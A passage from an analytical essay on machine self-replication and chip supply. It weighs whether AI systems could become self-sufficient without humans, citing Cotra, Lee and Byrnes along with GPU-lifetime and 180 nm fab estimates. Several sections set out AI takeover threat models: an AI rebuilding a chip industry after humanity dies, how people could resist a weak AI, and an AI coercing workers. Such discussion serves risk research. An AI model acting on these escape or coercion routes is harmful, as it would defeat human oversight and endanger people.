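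His case against chips also rests largely on what is scarce on the Moon. A machine economy on Earth would have plenty of carbon, water, chlorine and fluorspar. It would still need the chemical plants but would have less reason to give up transistors.

### Dependence on imported chips

Imported chips are cheap by weight. Suppose the robot arm and its cabinet weigh 200 kilograms and its chips 100 grams in their packages. A factory that made everything except the chips would have 99.95 per cent closure by mass, and each ton of imported chips would become 2,000 tons of robots. In general, the multiplier is

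1/(1 − c)

where c is the closure. At 96 per cent it is 25.

The objection is that measuring closure by mass hides how much the factory depends on its supplier. A thought experiment in the NASA study illustrates this with a row of finished robots, each lacking only a fuse. The first robot picks up a fuse and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all the work of building its neighbour was already done. A factory that builds its own robots and plugs in imported chips does far more of the work, but it still stops growing when the chips run out.

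A stockpile only postpones this. One ton of chips is enough for 10,000 arms. If ten arms double in number every year, they use up that ton in ten years, and a second ton lasts just one more year. With steady deliveries of a ton a year, growth stops being exponential. If the chips in an arm last ten years, the number of arms levels off at 100,000, and if deliveries then end, all the arms stop working within a decade.

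Partial closure is still very useful for an economy that can trade. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC was about to open a factory where robots would make other robots, with only 100 supervisors and a first-year output of about $70 million. The factory could be productive without making every part itself.

An economy that had to manage without imports could first replace the chips it uses most. In the robot arm, all but six of the 108 parts can come from processes of about 1980 or earlier. If the factory made those and imported only the other six, the vision chips, each ton of imports would supply about 18 times as many arms, assuming that all the chips weigh about the same. If the economy doubled every year, that would allow a little over four more years of growth. More importantly, if the imports ended, the existing arms could keep doing repetitive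 work that needs no camera.

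## Would simpler chips let AI do without human chipmakers?

Even if a robot arm keeps working after imports end, someone still has to repair it and the factories that supply it. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether AI systems could ever do all of this work themselves, and much of the dispute is about chipmaking.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The population includes its chips, robots and power supply, and the industry that makes them. Cotra cares about this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop working too.

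The definition requires more than ability. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that an AI that could run power plants would not count if people had never given it the robots to do so. The definition also requires more than keeping existing machines running. AI systems could at first make more copies by running their software more efficiently, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build more chips. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

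Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he gives a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee doubts their hands and, above all, their durability, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most businesses. He notes that one company's delivery robots worked well on pavements six years ago but still aren't everywhere. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest. He thinks even an AI that directed unskilled workers through earpieces would need tens of millions of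 workers. Cotra thinks a few thousand people and millions of robots might be enough.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee also imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use every day but haven't written down.

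Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs because automating them is profitable, so the systems will pick up the know-how before anyone disappears. Cotra adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions whether automating the jobs would be profitable, since he assumes fabs have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly for repairs. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips.

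A simpler process would leave less to learn. Zeloof's Z1 took 66 steps, while the longest modern processes take up to 1,400, so far fewer steps could depend on unwritten tricks. Some unwritten knowledge would still be needed, as East Germany found when its engineers got confidential American instructions that were nearly useless to them.

Simpler chips weaken one of Cotra's two replies and strengthen the other. AI systems can learn on the job only in existing factories, and hardly anyone still runs a 10 µm process for profit. Most of the people who had the know-how in 1971 have retired. Trial and error, however, becomes much faster. A laboratory running one experiment at a time could complete about 700 a year on the twelve-hour Z1 process, but only four on a modern process that takes three months. Real factories narrow this gap by testing many wafers in parallel and repeating only the steps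 in question.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who proposed using electron-beam machines in bulk, thinks an AI could rebuild a chip industry from very little. His argument, made in online discussions, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose all humans die at once and leave behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel, and it controls two robots.
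2. The robots collect more chips and panels. Every chip they set up runs another copy of the AI, and they build more robots from scavenged parts.
3. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years or more. Byrnes says that GPUs can last for decades too, and the AI would keep them cool and free of dust because it could not replace them.
4. The AI uses this time to build a chip industry that is much simpler than ours. Companies have optimised today's supply chain for cost, so its complexity doesn't show that chipmaking has to be complex.
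5. The AI can therefore choose tools that no company would buy. Byrnes imagines warehouses covering square kilometres, filled with millions of electron-beam machines that are slow but easy to build.

Byrnes doesn't predict that everyone will die at once. He assumes it to find out where exactly he and his critics disagree.

The claim about cost is partly right. About half of SkyWater's masks at 130 nm are there because of the products its customers want, and factories in the 1970s made processors with seven masks. But a chip industry that ignored cost would still need purified silicon and sodium-free water.

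The warehouses would also have to be very large. Matching one modern scanner on a 10 nm grid would take roughly 140,000 electron-beam machines, which would fill about a square kilometre if each took up 7 square metres, including the space around it. A large fab has dozens of scanners. If each machine needed one day of repairs a month, maintaining those 140,000 would occupy 4,600 robots around the clock. A large machine economy could supply that many robots, but one that had just started with two could not. Coarser chips would need far fewer machines.

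### Power, worn-out robots and people

Byrnes assumed the AI would have solar panels that were not connected to the grid. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a competent engineer could rewire one with car batteries and other common parts. His main critic in one discussion missed the assumption of off-grid panels and objected that, without people, the grid would collapse within days and the generators would break within weeks or months, so the AI would have two weeks at most. Once the assumption was clear, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

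The numbers support that concession for a small start. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts, or 17 kilowatt-hours a day. A 5-kilowatt rooftop system produces about 18 kilowatt-hours a day if it averages 15 per cent of its peak power. One roof can therefore run one H100 if batteries power the chip at night or it pauses until morning. The world's AI chips use more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Supplying 10 gigawatts would take about 67 gigawatts of panels, a small part of the more than 2,000 gigawatts already installed.

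The critic also expects the first AI capable of all this to need more computing than Byrnes assumes, and solar panels don't remove that doubt. If the AI needs a whole data centre rather than one scavenged GPU, it can't spread from house to house, and it has to keep the data centre's cooling, network and power supply working from the first day.

A participant in a related discussion raised the problem of wear. Robots built from salvaged car parts would be less precise and less reliable than the robots that built them, and the work would wear out the builders. The population grows only while each robot builds more than one working successor before it fails. Suppose the first robots build two each and this number falls by 10 per cent with every generation. The generations would then grow to about 14 times the original number and shrink from the eighth onwards. The robots would have to learn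 to make good new parts, such as bearings and motors, before that point.

The scenario also leaves out human resistance, since it has no people left. In reality, people could cut the power or destroy the chips while the AI was still weak. Byrnes answers that people could also have stopped Stalin, who had no superhuman abilities, but they didn't. His critic replies that Stalin already held a powerful office, waited patiently and took over a country whose industry other people kept running. The critic accepts that AI could take over eventually but thinks it would first have to automate much of the economy, which takes time. Cotra adds that if an AI population still depended on only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might find enough volunteers or coerce enough workers. A simpler chip industry would need fewer specialists, which could bring that number down.

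### How long would salvaged chips last?

If S accelerators are in use and each lasts L years on average, about S/L fail each year, and the fabs have to make that many to keep the number steady. If the fabs make none, and chips fail at the same rate at any age, the share still working after t years is exp(−t/L).

Chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 12 to 16 million of those were probably running. The stock tripled that year, so it must be considerably larger by now. The calculation below uses 16 million.

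L is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quote to a post by an anonymous investor, who probably got it from a service that pays insiders for interviews. He also lists evidence that AI chips last longer. Google has claimed that some of its own still run at full load after eight years, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, GPUs that Nvidia began selling in 2020. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, then for several more years in lighter work.

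The best data on chip failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019, but researchers have drawn very different conclusions from them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, takes 2.8 years as the average time to failure and assumes that about 30 per cent of chips fail each year. At that rate, about four fifths of Titan's GPUs would have failed. In the cleaned data behind *SSH-Net* (2026), a study of failure prediction, only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22 per cent, ever had one of the two faults it counts. The original study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, covers over 100,000 years of GPU operation, and 4,220 failures in that time imply a failure rate of about 4 per cent a year and a mean life of about 24 years. The most likely explanation is that 2.8 years is the average for only the GPUs that failed.

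A newer estimate lies between these two. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, GPU and memory faults interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. Tom's Hardware converts this to an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent, though not every fault destroyed a chip.

| Evidence | Failures a year | Mean life | Replacements a year for 16 million H100s | Left after 7 years without production | Left after 20 years |
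|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | 30% | 3.3 years | 4.8 million | 12% | 0.2% |
| Meta's H100s | 9% | 11 years | 1.4 million | 53% | 17% |
| Titan, all GPUs | 4.2% | 24 years | 0.7 million | 75% | 43% |

East Germany took seven years to reach its calculator chip, and China took roughly twenty to start testing a 28 nm-class lithography machine. Even in the worst case, about 40,000 H100s would still work after twenty years. An AI that needed only a few thousand could also keep the rest as spares, which would probably age more slowly while switched off.

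The twenty-year figures are uncertain because nobody has tracked a large group of AI chips for that long. Many solder joints and capacitors may begin to fail at around the same age. Good cooling would help, as Byrnes assumes. In Titan's coolest cages, over 90 per cent of the GPUs in the best positions survived six years, against a little over 60 per cent in the worst. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years in its sales data, but companies also retire working chips because newer ones do more per watt. An AI that couldn't get newer chips wouldn't have that reason to retire working ones.

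Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026, *DumpsterCluster*) tried salvage by building a cluster from 128 used V100s (GPUs released in 2018) and second-hand processors, memory and circuit boards. They ran language models on it for a year. By March 2026 a used V100 cost about $60 and the whole cluster about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for eight new B200s.

A single V100 is too small for a model with 70 billion parameters, so Cao and colleagues gave each GPU one or more of the model's layers and had it pass its results to the next. This needs only about 3 gigabytes a second between GPUs, far less than the usual method, which splits every layer across several GPUs. They stress-tested the used parts before installing them and recommend having 10 per cent spares.

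The cluster's main weakness was its energy use. On an average electricity grid, it caused about four times the carbon emissions of current hardware per token when running a model with 8 billion parameters, and over 40 times when running one with 70 billion. If nearly all of those emissions come from electricity, an AI relying on salvaged V100s would need about 40 times as many solar panels to run the larger model as it would with new chips. Cao and colleagues also had a working market for spare parts, and people to assemble them, so their cluster shows that old chips remain useful but not that robots could collect and install them.

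Like any stockpile, salvaged chips can't support growth for long. Starting with 100,000 H100s and doubling every year, an AI population would use up all 16 million in a little over seven years. To keep growing at a rate g, it would have to produce

S (g + 1/L)

chips a year. Doubling every year means g = 0.69, so with Meta's failure rate the population would need nearly nine times as many new chips as it would to hold steady. An AI that lived on salvage alone would therefore not meet Cotra's definition, however long its chips lasted.

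### Replacing them with 180 nm chips

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 4,000 trillion 4-bit ones by the counting rule used earlier. At 180 nm, a square centimetre of silicon does about 0.2 trillion. Matching one H100 would therefore take 20,000 chips of one square centimetre, or 64 wafers of 200 mm, and 40 kilowatts. With perfect yield and no allowance for memory, holding the whole stock steady would take:

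| Mean life | 180 nm chips a year (1 cm² each) | 200 mm wafers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 96 billion | 310 million |
| 11 years | 29 billion | 92 million |
| 24 years | 13 billion | 43 million |

The world's fabs can process roughly 400 million wafers of this size a year, counting every node. Power would be at least as serious a problem. Once 180 nm chips had replaced the whole stock, they would use 640 gigawatts. Solar panels average about 15 per cent of their peak output, so supplying that much power would take about 4,300 gigawatts of panels, more than the world has installed.

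So 180 nm chips can't sustain today's amount of AI computing, but an AI population might need far less. India's fab in Mohali starts about 6,600 wafers a year, enough to match 100 H100s. If the chips last 11 years, the fab could sustain the equivalent of about 1,100 H100s.

One AI also needs less than an H100's peak speed, because an H100 can serve many users at once. The earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model can be scaled up to a machine that stores 80 gigabytes of weights, as much as an H100's memory holds, and writes ten words a second. Such a machine would take about 10 wafers to build and 4.4 kilowatts to run. The Mohali fab could make 660 of them a year and keep about 7,000 in service.

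Robots with smaller models would need even fewer wafers. A robot-control model the size of OpenVLA takes about half a wafer of chips. Ten million robots with one each would need 5 million wafers and then, at the same failure rate, about 450,000 a year to replace failures, roughly the output of one large factory. Today's models of that size can't run a mine or repair a fab, and nobody knows how large a model would have to be to do so. Chips made at 180 nm would be enough if the planning took 80 gigabytes and each robot needed a few gigabytes, but not if every copy of the model needed thousands of H100s.

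### How much would AI speed up today's fabs?

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States is much more pessimistic. The engineer estimates that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots, world chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7 per cent. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 per cent to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent. After three years, total output would be only 4 to 6 per cent higher than without the AI.

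The engineer calls the figures a guess, but the reasons behind them come from experience. The most advanced fabs need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which take 12 to 18 months to deliver. Concrete needs weeks to harden. Faults often come from interactions between distant steps, so even with excellent analysis, a fab has to run real wafers for months to find them. Robots would add little, because these fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair. A robot would also need months of testing before anyone trusted it with a $300 million machine.

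This forecast is about expanding an already enormous industry, and most of the obstacles come from the industry's most advanced products. A fab that makes 180 nm chips needs no extreme-ultraviolet machines, and each trial run takes less time because the process has fewer steps. Concrete would still take weeks to harden, and a new fab's staff would still have to learn from their own failures. The engineer lists discoveries that would change the conclusion, including a different way of printing fine patterns that industry could build quickly and in large numbers. Byrnes believes electron beams already offer this, provided that users can accept how slow they are.

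In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that help to separate the two questions. Machines are "adequate" in a sector if they can produce anything at all there without people, even if output collapses. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. She expects AI to reach all three in AI research first, and then to learn mining, chipmaking and other physical work with far less training data than today's systems need.

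Simpler chips would make the adequacy threshold easier to reach but would do little for the other two, because a crude fab can't compete with a modern one. The Samsung engineer's forecast is almost irrelevant to adequacy. If machines alone ran a fab the size of Mohali's, along with the mines, chemical plants and power supply it depends on, they would reach that threshold while making less than 0.002 per cent of the world's wafers.
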